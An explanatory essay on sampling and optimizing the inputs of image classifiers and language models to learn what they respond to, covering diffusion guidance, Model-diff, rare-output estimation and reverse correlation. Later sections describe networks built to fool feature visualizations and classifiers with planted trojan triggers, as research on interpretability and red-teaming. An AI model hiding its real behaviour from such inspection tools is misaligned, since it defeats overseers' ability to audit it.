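Diffusion models, now commonly used to generate images, start from pure noise and remove it over many small steps. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of log p(c|x), multiplied by a number γ, to each step. This is meant to sample from p(x) × p(c|x)^γ, but *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that guidance does not do so faithfully.

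One reason is easiest to see when the classifier gives every finished image a probability of either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to the power γ changes nothing, so the target is the same for every γ. Halfway through the process, however, the image is still noisy and its probability is between 0 and 1. Guidance multiplies the gradient by γ at that point, so its push is γ times as strong as it should be for that target. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) says that practitioners typically set γ above 1 because the pictures look better, although they are less varied. Someone studying a classifier may therefore never see some kinds of image that it accepts.

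Ordinary classifiers are also not trained on half-noisy images, so some methods apply the classifier to an estimate of the finished image, which is an average over the possible results. If the noisy image could still become either a 0 or a 1, this average is a blur of both, and the classifier's output for the blur can be very different from its average output for the two digits. *Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors* (2026) confirms that such approximations prevent these methods from sampling the target distribution.

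Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the error. It generates many images in parallel, gives each one a weight that compensates for the difference between the guided process and the target distribution, and regularly replaces low-weight images with copies of high-weight ones. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) writes the target as the prior times a preference function, which can be the classifier's probability. If a few images have nearly all the weight, the final set consists mostly of their copies. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) cites a 2023 report of such a collapse on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

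Another option is to run a Markov chain over the starting noise, which samples from the right distribution in the long run. Venkatraman and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a flow model, a relative of diffusion models that turns 3,072 random numbers into a picture. The average log-probability of the requested class rose from −5.88 to −2.80. Their own method, which trains a second network to produce suitable starting noise, reached −3.35 with a better FID (34.3 against 46.7) and didn't need the classifier's gradient.

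Neither method seems to have sampled accurately. Under exact sampling, the average of ln p(c|x) can't be lower than ln p(c), because t ln t is convex. If the ten classes are about equally common among the generated images, this limit is about ln 0.1, or −2.30, even for a classifier that ignores the image. A good classifier should average much closer to zero. Averages this low could come from a minority of samples that the classifier confidently assigned to other classes.

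### Diffusion models that only optimize

Much of the recent work on explaining classifiers with diffusion models searches for the best image rather than sampling. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusted the starting noise and text input of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to maximize a chosen score, such as the difference between two classifiers' confidence in the same class.

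This search exposed errors in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text and can classify images by comparing them with class names. CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" on a starry background as the key on a keyboard. Augustin and colleagues retrieved real images of the same kinds from a large collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them, so the errors weren't artifacts of the generated images. The search doesn't show how often these errors occur.

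*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the words of a prompt instead. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the classifier's response determines how to change the words. A vision-language model then writes a report on what the successful pictures have in common. The method needs no training data, but more of its components could introduce a feature that the classifier doesn't use. For example, if the best prompt names a seabird, Stable Diffusion may draw water behind it whether or not the classifier uses water.

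*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) also optimizes images, and keeps them realistic by matching the statistics of their features inside the network to those of real images.

A larger group of methods edits a given photograph until the classifier's answer changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to decide which regions to edit, and *FiRe* (2026) reviews several related methods. Each edit shows one way to change the answer for one photograph. *LeapFactual* (2025) notes that the optimization typically stops just past the classifier's boundary, which may be some distance from the true boundary between the classes. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) searches a generator's latent space for images with balanced confidences. These images resemble the ambiguous digits from Bayes-TrEx, but the search doesn't return them in proportion to their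 plausibility.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

A learned generator already encodes what dogs and volcanoes look like, which makes it hard to tell what the classifier contributed. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) uses no learned generator. It represents an image as a sum of layers with resolutions from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, all enlarged to full size. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers together until CLIP's representation of the image matches its representation of a text. Each step averages the gradient over 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image.

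The layers make broad shapes form before fine speckles. A change to the single-pixel layer affects all 50,176 pixels in each colour, so that layer's gradient is the sum of theirs. It therefore changes the overall brightness 50,176 times as fast as the finest layer does, while fine speckles get no such boost.

This is a much weaker prior than a generator. The finest layer can represent any image by itself, so the method rules out no images and assigns them no probabilities. It only makes the search more likely to end at a smooth picture. It also optimizes rather than samples. In Fort and Whitaker's comparison, optimizing pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Random shifts, added noise and an ensemble of three CLIP models produced some structure, but only the version with layers produced a coherent picture. That picture's balance of coarse and fine detail also matched that of natural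 photographs.

The layers contain no information about volcanoes, so a recognizable volcano is good evidence that CLIP's representation captures something of how one looks. It doesn't show that CLIP scores volcanoes higher than noise, since noise-like images can match the text just as well. Fort and Whitaker also steered the pictures with extra prompts, including "Optical Character Recognition" with a negative weight, because following CLIP's gradient otherwise tended to put the requested words in the image. Those words are also evidence of what CLIP matches to the text, and the extra prompt hides that evidence.

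## Sampling inputs of text classifiers and language models

A text classifier receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary and N positions in the sequence, there are V^N possible inputs. DistilBERT, a small language model that engineers often adapt for classification, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about 10²⁸⁷ possible sequences of 64 tokens. This is far fewer than the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST images, but the sampler has to choose from about 1.95 million single-token changes at each step, compared with 199,920 single-pixel changes for MNIST.

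These changes are also more drastic. A pixel can become slightly darker, but no word is a slightly weaker "not", and deleting "not" from "not a good film" reverses the meaning. Tokens have identification numbers, but neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated words. Samplers can instead represent each token as a list of 30,522 numbers, all zero except a single 1. Any two different tokens are then equally far apart, so the discrete Langevin proposal, which discourages large changes, penalizes every replacement equally. Gradient estimates are also less reliable for word replacements than for small changes in grey level, so the sampler rejects more proposals.

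A sampler can even produce token sequences that no text would produce. For example, DistilBERT's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps "unable" as one token, but a sampler can propose the word as two tokens, "un" and "able".

### A sentiment classifier and its keywords

Liu and colleagues trained DistilBERT to 91% accuracy on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They then sampled inputs of 66 tokens, the longest length in the collection, and 10 tokens, a typical length. Each input begins and ends with a fixed marker token, which leaves 64 and 8 tokens free to vary.

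One of the short samples is "brave searing vivid nbl restoring uploaded sleeps loyalists". Its logit for positive sentiment is 7, which is 99.9% confidence in a classifier with a single logit. The paper includes eight strings like this. None is a sentence, but each contains at least one word of praise, such as "refreshing", "beautifully" or "inspiring". The long samples are similar, and one with the same logit contains both "dazzling" and "sucks". Liu and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies mostly on positive keywords and ignores grammar, and that its precision over the input space is very low, if not exactly zero.

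This evidence comes from one trained network and, for the longer inputs, from 15 logit bins with around 200 samples each. The number of independent samples may be much smaller. All five long strings in the paper have "dazzling textual" as their second and third words, and four of them begin with "positive". A preference for praise could explain "dazzling", but it is unlikely to explain why "textual" is always the third word. The strings more likely come from a chain that hadn't moved far, so they don't show how varied the accepted inputs are.

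The keyword explanation is plausible but needs a direct test. One test is to delete either "dazzling" or a neutral word from the same sampled string and compare how far the logit falls. If the classifier relies on keywords, deleting "dazzling" should lower the logit much more.

As with images, near-zero precision is unsurprising because good inputs are rare. If a fluent writer has about 50 reasonable choices for each token, only about 1 in 10¹⁷⁸ sequences of 64 tokens is fluent. Precision also depends on what the judges are asked. "Brave searing vivid" is not a film review, but someone asked only about the sentiment of the words might well call it positive.

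### Negative log-likelihood in place of a logit

A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token, so it has no class logit to sample. Liu and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a whole sequence instead:

NLL(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the model's probability for a token, given the tokens before it. A low NLL means the model predicted the sequence well. At an NLL of 3, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 1 in 20.

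The output distribution ρ(z) now counts the sequences with each NLL. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can also generate its own inputs, one token at a time, and this gives a simple formula for the count. Any particular sequence with an NLL of z has a probability of exp(−Nz). If P(z) is the share of the model's generated sequences with an NLL near z, then

ρ(z) ≈ P(z) × exp(Nz)

as long as the NLL includes the first token. Since P(z) can't exceed 1, at most exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, sequences of 25 tokens can have an NLL near 2. The formula also offers a check on a Markov chain. A researcher can generate ordinary text, record how often each NLL occurs, and compare the result with the sampler's estimate wherever P(z) is not too small to measure.

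The sequences with the lowest NLLs are mostly repeated words. In Liu and colleagues' samples from GPT-2 small, 25-token sequences with an NLL around 1.5 included one that repeated "grocery stores". Samples from Llama 2, a larger model from 2023, repeated "of the" or "up" at NLLs around 2.3 or 2.4. A 2019 paper they cite had already linked very low NLLs to repetitive text.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a five-token phrase has an NLL of 6 per token the first time it appears, but only 0.1 per token in each repeat, because the model then predicts the repetition. Five copies have an average NLL of (5 × 6 + 20 × 0.1)/25, or 1.28 per token. Each such sequence is far more probable than any one sentence of normal prose, but there are so few of them that ordinary generation seldom produces one.

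At an NLL of about 3.5, the samples from GPT-2 small included an email address and a company's address, though the researchers couldn't verify the latter. They warn that sampling might recover private training data. At around 5.5, the text was much harder to understand. Human judgements of quality therefore don't always improve as the NLL falls, and accepting everything below some threshold would include the repeated words. The observations for 25-token sequences from GPT-2 small come from 30 bins of 30 to 300 distinct samples each. There were only 10 bins for Llama 2.

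In the 2025 journal version, Liu and colleagues also evaluated OLMo, an openly released language model. They write in the abstract that they could analyze "interesting patterns" in the inputs, but they give no figures for OLMo there.

### Model-diff

Two language models can have similar benchmark scores and still disagree about which texts are likely. *Model-diff*, the 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, looks for such disagreements in four steps:

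1. Choose a range of NLLs that contains readable text, such as 2 to 4.
2. Use parallel tempering with reweighting to sample sequences that model A scores within this range, giving each sequence equal weight. Do the same for model B.
3. Score each sequence with the other model too, and compute the difference D = NLL_A − NLL_B.
4. Count the positive and negative differences in each set of samples, then divide by the number of shared inputs in that set, meaning those that both models score within the range.

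The last step normalizes four counts the way OmniInput does to compare recall. In the paper's example, A has 100 samples, 80 of them shared, and D is negative for 60 of the 100 and positive for 40. B has 300 samples, 200 of them shared, and D is negative for 150 of the 300 and positive for 150. Dividing A's two counts by 80 and B's by 200 gives 3 : 2 : 3 : 3, the ratio in the full population.

Liu and colleagues checked the method on sequences of eight digits, of which there are only 10⁸. They trained two small GPT-2-style networks on 500,000 of the roughly 3.8 million sequences whose digits add up to a multiple of 30. Both networks then generated only valid sequences but still differed in their NLLs. The table compares the sampled ratios with those from scoring all 10⁸ sequences, and also includes results for real language models. Each row is scaled so that its first count is 1.

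| Models A and B | Tokens | From A, higher NLL under B | From A, lower NLL under B | From B, lower NLL under A | From B, higher NLL under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large digit models, sampled | 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| The same models, all sequences | 8 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
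| Llama and Llama 2 (7 billion weights each) | 25 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

The sampled digit ratios are within about 4% of the true ones. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 did not reproduce the true distribution, because it favours low negative log-likelihoods.

For the real models, nearly every sequence had a lower NLL under the model it was sampled from. Liu and colleagues also conclude that larger models generally assign low NLLs to more sequences. Their main evidence is the comparison on 100-token sequences, where GPT-2 medium appears to have about 30 times as many sequences in the chosen NLL range as GPT-2 small.

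However, the two samples in that comparison are inconsistent with each other. The shared inputs are the sequences that both models score between 4 and 5, so a fair sample of them should contain the same mix of positive and negative values of D whichever model supplied it. Yet D was negative for every sequence from GPT-2 small and positive for every sequence from GPT-2 medium, always by at least about 0.2. At least one set of shared inputs must therefore be unrepresentative. Since the method divides by the size of these sets, the factor of 30 can't be trusted. Its reported uncertainty of 3.14 is the spread over three runs, which wouldn't reflect this error if all the runs got stuck in similar ways.

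The sampled texts also suggest poor mixing. All three of the low-NLL, 100-token samples from GPT-2 small printed in the paper begin with "Katotas draw hugs". The 25-token comparisons can be consistent only if shared inputs made up at most a few per cent of the samples.

The choice of range also matters. If P(z) is roughly constant near an NLL of 4, the number of 25-token sequences grows by a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12, for every 0.1 increase in NLL. More than 90% of the sequences with an NLL between 2 and 4 then lie above 3.9. A comparison that weights all sequences equally mostly reflects the least predictable texts in the range, and moving the upper limit slightly could change the totals a lot.

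Some results depend less on the counts. GPT-2 medium gave higher NLLs to some database-like text from GPT-2 small, while GPT-2 small gave higher NLLs to text about media decoders and computer hardware from GPT-2 medium. People also scored 25-token samples on which the two models differed by 0.6 to 1. Precision was almost the same, at 0.56 for GPT-2 small and 0.58 for GPT-2 medium. Recall, on a relative scale, was 0.32 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for GPT-2 medium, though these figures depend on the counts. Liu and colleagues judged GPT-2 medium the better model.

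They also tried the method as a test for plagiarism, on a copy of GPT-2 small with small random numbers added to every weight. Two independently trained models each gave higher NLLs to the other's samples. But the original GPT-2 small gave lower NLLs to almost all the samples from its noisy copy, whether the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.00001. This pattern might help identify a copied model, although retraining the copy, rather than just adding noise, might remove it.

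### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A developer may want to know how often a language model will produce a very unlikely output. In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of this problem with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They drew each input token independently from a known distribution and estimated the probability that a chosen target token would get the highest logit. If the target token gets the highest logit on only one in a billion inputs, a sample of a million random inputs will almost certainly contain no example.

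Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. One way to do this is to run Metropolis–Hastings over the input tokens, with a target proportional to p(x) × exp(s(x)/T). Here p(x) is the original input distribution, and s(x) is the target token's logit minus the highest logit, so it is zero when the output occurs and negative otherwise. Giving each sample a weight of exp(−s(x)/T) undoes the bias, and the estimated probability is

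(total weight of samples with the output) / (total weight of all samples)

For example, suppose that one input in a billion produces the output and all the others have s = −20. At T = 1, about a third of the samples produce it. Each of the other samples has a weight of exp(20), or about 485 million, so the weighted estimate is still one in a billion. Poor mixing biases this estimate just as it biases ρ(z).

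Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activations, and that both beat plain random sampling. One extrapolation method fits a bell curve to the gap between the highest logit and the target token's logit, and uses it to estimate the probability that the gap closes. Extrapolation is still useful when nobody can find an input that produces the output.

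In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and sampled the model's completions instead. They used a model with 8 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, and asked how often it writes something very hard to read. They measured reading difficulty with the automated readability index, a standard formula based on characters per word and words per sentence.

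Their chain cuts the current completion at some point and has the model write a new ending. If φ(x) is the readability score and the target is the model's own distribution times exp(bφ(x)), the acceptance probability for completions of a fixed length, cut at a random position, is

min{1, exp(b(φ(x′) − φ(x)))}

The model's probabilities cancel because the model generated both endings. A positive b favours text that is harder to read. At b = 1, the sampler accepts a drop of 2 in the score about 14% of the time.

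Dorman and colleagues combined runs at several values of b and compared the result with 4.2 million ordinary completions, which used about as many tokens. The chains could measure probability densities orders of magnitude lower than the ordinary completions could. The researchers discarded samples with an R-hat of 1.1 or more, but some estimates for the rarest completions still changed substantially when they doubled the number of steps. They think these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

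In one of the rarest completions, which were not sophisticated prose, a character's name turned into "Trurururu" and kept growing. The readability formula adds 4.71 times the average number of characters per word, so 100 extra characters in one word of a 60-word text raise the score by almost 8. The model also gave such text a high probability, as it did the repeated words at low NLLs. A sampler may therefore raise the score in ways the researcher did not have in mind when choosing it.

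### Choices as the acceptance step

Researchers can't read a logit for some categories, such as those in a person's mind. To learn what a person counts as a typical giraffe, Sanborn and Griffiths proposed using the person's choices to decide each step of the Markov chain. The computer shows the current example and a slightly changed one, and the person picks the one that better fits the category, which becomes the current example.

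This works if people choose in proportion to how well each example fits. If π(x) is that degree of fit, the chance of accepting the new example x′ is

A = π(x′) / (π(x) + π(x′))

This is the Barker acceptance rule. If a proposed example is three times as probable under π as the current one, the chain moves to it 75% of the time. With symmetric proposals, the flow from x to x′ is proportional to π(x)π(x′)/(π(x) + π(x′)). Swapping x and x′ leaves this unchanged, so detailed balance holds and the chain converges to π without requiring an explicit formula for it.

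*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) replaced the person with a language model and compared this with direct prompting, in which the model is asked to produce examples of the category. Adaptive samplers based on MCMC were significantly more efficient and better at recovering human-like representations.

The samples depend on how the model chooses between options. If it chooses in proportion to π(x)² instead of π(x), the chain samples from π², which overrepresents the most typical examples. If it always picks the better example, the chain only searches for a maximum. If it always picks the first option and the order is randomized, the chain accepts half of all proposals regardless of their content, and the samples reflect the proposal rule rather than the category.

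*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (2025) applies the same idea to gambles. A language model repeatedly chooses between two gambles, and the chain of chosen gambles gives a distribution over the risks it prefers. The researchers then look for a matching direction in the model's activations, which they can use to shift its preferences. If adding that direction changes the model's choices as predicted, this is evidence that the distribution captured something the model uses.

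## What sampled inputs can and cannot prove about learned features

Researchers sample a classifier's inputs partly to learn which features it responds to. From their samples, Liu and colleagues concluded that the small digit CNN may rely on black backgrounds and doesn't use the shape of a digit. The argument has three premises:

- The samples are typical of the inputs that get a high logit.
- Whatever the samples have in common is what raises the logit.
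- Whatever the samples lack, the classifier doesn't use.

Liu and colleagues are cautious about the background but firmer about shape. In the 2023 version of OmniInput, they argue that if the CNN had used shape to reach its high accuracy, more of the samples would have had digit-like shapes.

Whether the samples are typical depends on the target distribution and on how well the chain mixed. The other two premises can be false even when the sampler works perfectly.

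### What the samples have in common

High-logit samples may share a trait only because nearly all images have it. This problem is worst when many images get a high output. Liu and colleagues found that a ten-class network for CIFAR-10 photographs assigned many meaningless images to a class with nearly full confidence. Samples drawn from such high-output images can look much like random images, whatever the network has learned.

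Comparing the samples with random images addresses this, as does comparing samples from different logit ranges. Both comparisons show that black backgrounds are associated with high logits in the CNN. About half the pixels in a random image are darker than mid-grey, so a mostly black image practically never occurs by chance, and black backgrounds became more common as the logit rose.

But a classifier that uses only shape can produce the same trend. Suppose the template in the 100-pixel classifier is a white "1" of 20 pixels on a black background of 80. Random images have 50 black pixels on average, samples at T = 1 have 56, and samples at T = 0.1 have 79. The images get blacker as the logit rises because most of the template is black. Turning a white background pixel black raises the logit by 0.4, while turning a white stroke pixel black lowers it by 0.4. Separating the two explanations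 requires comparing pixels on the stroke with pixels off it.

### What the samples lack

The template classifier uses nothing but shape, yet its samples at T = 1 look like noise. A feature can raise the logit and still be missing from the samples because it is rare. Suppose a share p of all images have some feature, which always adds Δ to the logit, and that images with and without it are otherwise alike. With the target exp(f/T),

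odds of the feature in a sample = [p / (1 − p)] × exp(Δ/T)

For one pixel of the template, p is 1/2 and Δ is 0.4. At T = 1 the odds of a match are 1.49 to 1, a probability of 59.9%.

Suppose a digit classifier responds to a 3 by 3 patch in one corner whose nine pixels are all in the brightest tenth of grey levels. One random image in a billion has such a patch. If the patch adds 20 to the logit, a third of the samples at T = 1 will contain it. If it adds 10, only about 1 in 45,000 will. Adding 10 can still raise a probability from under 1% to over 99%, so a researcher could look through a thousand exact samples and miss a feature that can determine the predicted class.

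A whole digit is far rarer than a small patch. By the estimate given earlier, fewer than 1 in 10⁸⁴ images are bright 1s on dark backgrounds. Even if a classifier added 100 to the logit of each one, fewer than 1 in 10⁴⁰ samples at T = 1 would be such a 1. The absence of digits from the samples therefore shows only that any advantage the classifier gives them is too small to outweigh their rarity.

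### Averaging many samples

An average can reveal features that are too faint to see in any one sample. If a matching pixel in the template example counts as 1 and a mismatch as −1, the mean per pixel at T = 1 is 0.197. A single value has a standard deviation of 0.98, so the average of 1,000 independent samples has a standard error of

0.98 / √1,000 = 0.031

The mean is more than six standard errors above zero, so the sign of each pixel's average gives its colour in the template, and the chance of even one mistake among the 100 pixels is less than 1 in 10 million. With 100 samples, about two pixels would be wrong. If the samples are so correlated that 1,000 of them give only as much information as 50 independent ones, about eight pixels would be wrong.

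Psychologists call this method reverse correlation, and its result a classification image. They show people images with random noise and average the noise that led to each answer. *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* describes an extreme version, in which people looked at pure white noise and firmly believed they saw a letter S or, in a second experiment, a smile on a face. The researchers used reverse correlation to reconstruct the shapes behind these illusions. Neuroscientists similarly average the stimuli that come just before a neuron fires, and call the result a spike-triggered average.

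In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave a million white noise images to an MNIST classifier with 99.2% accuracy and averaged the images by predicted digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize, and digit shapes began to appear with as few as 10,000 images. Someone looking through a few hundred of these images one by one would have seen only static.

An average can also contain information that people can't see. The averages for logistic regression, a linear classifier, didn't look like digits, while the CNN's were recognizable. Borji and Lin used each set of averages as templates, assigning every test digit to the template it matched best. The logistic regression averages classified 47.6% of the test digits correctly and the CNN's 25.8%, compared with 10% by chance. The true logistic regression weights got 83.8%, so the averages captured only part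 of what that classifier uses.

Using structured noise reduces the number of samples needed. Borji and Lin made noise from wave patterns fitted to the training digits, and the accuracy of the CNN's templates rose to 35.5%. With noise from a briefly trained autoencoder, about 100 images were enough for a classification image. But noise that already contains faint digits can make the average look like a digit, much as a generator can add its own features. A fair comparison would require subtracting the average of all the noise images, whatever their predicted class.

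### When averages mislead

For Gaussian noise n with variance σ² in every pixel, and a response r(n),

E[n × r(n)] = σ² × E[∇r(n)]

The left side is the average noise image weighted by the response, and the right side is proportional to the response's average gradient. If the classifier compares every image with a single template, all the gradients point the same way and the average recovers the template. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* calls the single-template assumption strong and warns that the classification image may be distorted if it doesn't hold.

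Gradients that point in opposite directions can cancel completely. Some neurons in the visual cortex, known as complex cells, respond equally to a pattern and to the same pattern with light and dark reversed, so their spike-triggered average is flat. Neuroscientists can still find the pattern from how pixels vary together. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues describe both averaging and this covariance method for neurons that combine the outputs of several filters.

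The same method works for a template classifier that accepts both the template and its negative. Suppose half of the samples match the template in about 60 pixels and the other half match its negative in about 60. Their average is plain grey, but their variance is 4.9 in the direction of the template and only 0.96 in every perpendicular direction. The direction of greatest variance therefore gives the template, up to a reversal of black and white.

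Averaging samples can blur a feature that the classifier accepts in many positions. If a classifier accepts a stroke at any of 20 positions, each position has about a twentieth of the effect on the average that a single fixed position would have. The average needs about 400 times as many samples to be equally clear, and even then it shows a broad band instead of a stroke. Borji and Lin found that their averages for CIFAR-10 didn't resemble the objects, and they suggest that this may be because objects in those photographs aren't aligned the way MNIST digits are.

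Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin, in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, found a way to test whether people use one template for a category or several. People judged whether a faint white square was in the top or bottom half of a noisy image, and the square could be on the left or right. The researchers averaged the noise separately for each combination of square position and answer. If people used one template for "top", noise in the two top positions should matter equally, wherever the square was. If they used a separate template for each position, noise at the square's own position should matter more. The ratio of the effect at the square's own position to the effect at the other position was 1 in simulations with a single template, and about 2.5 both in simulations with several templates and for the four human observers.

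Researchers could run the same test on a classifier by adding noise to upright and slanted 1s and averaging the two sets separately. If the averages differed clearly, a single linear template couldn't explain the classifier's answers.

### Can the digit CNN represent a whole digit?

The missing digits may have more to do with the CNN's design than with its training. According to Liu and colleagues, the network has three 3 by 3 convolutions in sequence, with 3, 32 and 128 output channels.

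If the filters move one pixel at a time, each convolution extends the patch a feature depends on by one pixel on every side. After three convolutions, that patch is only 7 by 7 pixels, or 6% of the image, while a handwritten 1 is usually about 20 pixels tall. If the network then averages its features over the whole image, it can't detect whether patches line up to form a stroke, however it is trained. Cutting a 1 in half and moving the halves apart would affect only the patches near the cut.

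The network could still use local shape, so it is too strong to say that it doesn't use shape. Strokes in a 1 are mostly straight and those in a 0 mostly curved, and a 7 by 7 patch is large enough to show some of the difference.

Two other results fit this explanation. The network for 5 by 5 images, whose samples had recognizable centre pixels, is also a simple CNN, and if it has the same layers, one patch covers its entire image. The 2023 version of OmniInput reports that the small CNN was too simple to train as an energy-based model.

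This doesn't directly explain the ResNet-18's similar samples, though that run hadn't converged. A better test would be to replace the CNN's averaging with a layer that keeps the position of each feature, then train the modified network on the same images and sample it again.

Reverse correlation would be little help with the original CNN. If the CNN weighs all positions equally, the average of its samples should be almost uniform away from the edges, even if it detects strokes well. Borji and Lin's CNN also had pooling layers, but its averages looked like digits, so it must have kept some information about position.

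### From noise to real images

Even a correct account of how a network responds to static may not apply to photographs or handwritten digits. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two have nothing to do with each other. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones. They then combined them into a new unit A. Written as a formula, with a large constant k, it is

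A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A responds to feathers. E is 0 for a synthetic image, which makes A respond to donuts instead. Maximizing A therefore produces a picture of donuts, even though A does not respond to donuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of the photograph classifier Inception-V1, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

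*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) achieves a similar effect by fine-tuning a network's existing weights. The attacker has to know which distribution the starting images come from, and changes the network's behaviour only in a small part of the input space. This attack would be harder to carry out against a converged Markov chain, because the chain's samples don't depend on where it started. Convergence offers no protection against the circuit with the extra classifier, since E could learn to recognize sampled static too.

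Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They compared its activations for real photographs of a class with its activations for the synthetic image of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar in the last third. The researchers therefore recommend using synthetic images to explore hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

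They also prove that the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs are not enough to predict a network's other outputs. For example, between 0 and 1, both x and x¹⁰⁰ are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at x = 0.9 they equal 0.9 and about 0.00003. The proof doesn't directly cover samplers, which return inputs from the whole range of logits.

Sampling can also miss features that a network uses only on rare inputs. Suppose someone replaced the CNN's outputs for every recognizable digit with those of an ideal shape detector. As long as digits stayed rare among the inputs at every logit value, the samples would look the same as before. The two networks would use completely different features on the test set, but no one could tell them apart from any realistic number of samples.

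Liu and colleagues accept that some digits may be hidden among the CNN's high-logit inputs. They reply that a model is still bad if it gives good and bad inputs the same output, because someone then has to check each input by hand. This is a fair criticism of a classifier that might receive any input, but it concerns how far to trust a logit, not how the CNN tells real 0s from real 1s. It would apply equally to the network with the ideal shape detector. Liu and colleagues also point out that the same sampler found digits in the energy-based model, so it can find them in at least some models.

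### Changing the feature in real images

To find out whether the CNN uses the background on real digits, one can change the background of real digits and measure the logit. Booth and colleagues did something similar when they removed objects from rendered scenes. For the CNN, three possible explanations predict different results:

| Change to a real 1 | If it counts black patches | If it uses local strokes | If it uses the whole shape |
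|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the 1, leaving a black image | Logit rises | Logit falls | Logit falls |
| Cut the stroke into a few pieces and scatter them | Little change | Little change | Logit falls |
| Make the background dark grey | Logit falls | Little change | Little change |

Testing the all-black image takes the least compute, since it requires only one run of the classifier. If the CNN gives this image a high logit for "1", a stroke isn't necessary for a high "1" logit.

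MNIST contains no images with grey backgrounds, so the logit might fall simply because the picture is unfamiliar. Unaltered test images can serve as a control. Thick 1s contain fewer black patches than thin ones, so a network that counts black patches should give them lower logits.

### Planting a feature to find

Another way to test a method is to train a network to use a known feature and see whether the method finds it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with 12 "trojans", hidden triggers that make a photograph classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Four were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada".

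One study used nine methods to synthesize images that trigger each of a classifier's wrong answers. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people succeed more than half the time, and none worked when the trigger was a visual style. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, but the margin was not statistically significant.

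Finding the benchmark's trojans may be easier than finding real bugs, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association. The pasted pictures worked in 92 to 98% of cases, but the ordinary objects in only 31 to 43%. Casper and colleagues also caution that the results of a survey with only 12 trojans may depend on how they designed the questions.

None of the nine methods was a Markov chain sampler, and one that gives all pixel arrays equal weight would probably do badly here. The pasted pictures measured 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values. Even if the network could recognise the picture with any of a quarter of the possible levels for each value, the probability that a random image contains it at a given position would be about 1 in 10⁷³⁹⁸. The picture would have to raise the logit by about 17,000, according to the odds formula, to be common among samples at T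 = 1.

The 3 by 3 corner patch would be a fairer test for a sampler. A researcher could train a digit classifier to respond to the patch, measure how much it adds to the logit, and check whether it appears in the samples about as often as the formula predicts. If it appeared far less often, the chain probably hadn't mixed, although the shortfall could also arise because the patch adds different amounts to different images.

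Stephen Casper also set a public challenge with a hidden labelling rule. He trained a CNN to sort MNIST images into two groups by a secret rule, which it did with 95.58% accuracy, and gave a picture of a 1 as a hint. The solvers first looked for images that maximized the difference between the two outputs, without a clear result. They then did the same for each of the 200 units in a hidden layer. Some of the images resembled a 1, and others a 1 with black and white reversed. This led them to the score

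s = Σ xᵢ (cᵢ − 0.5)

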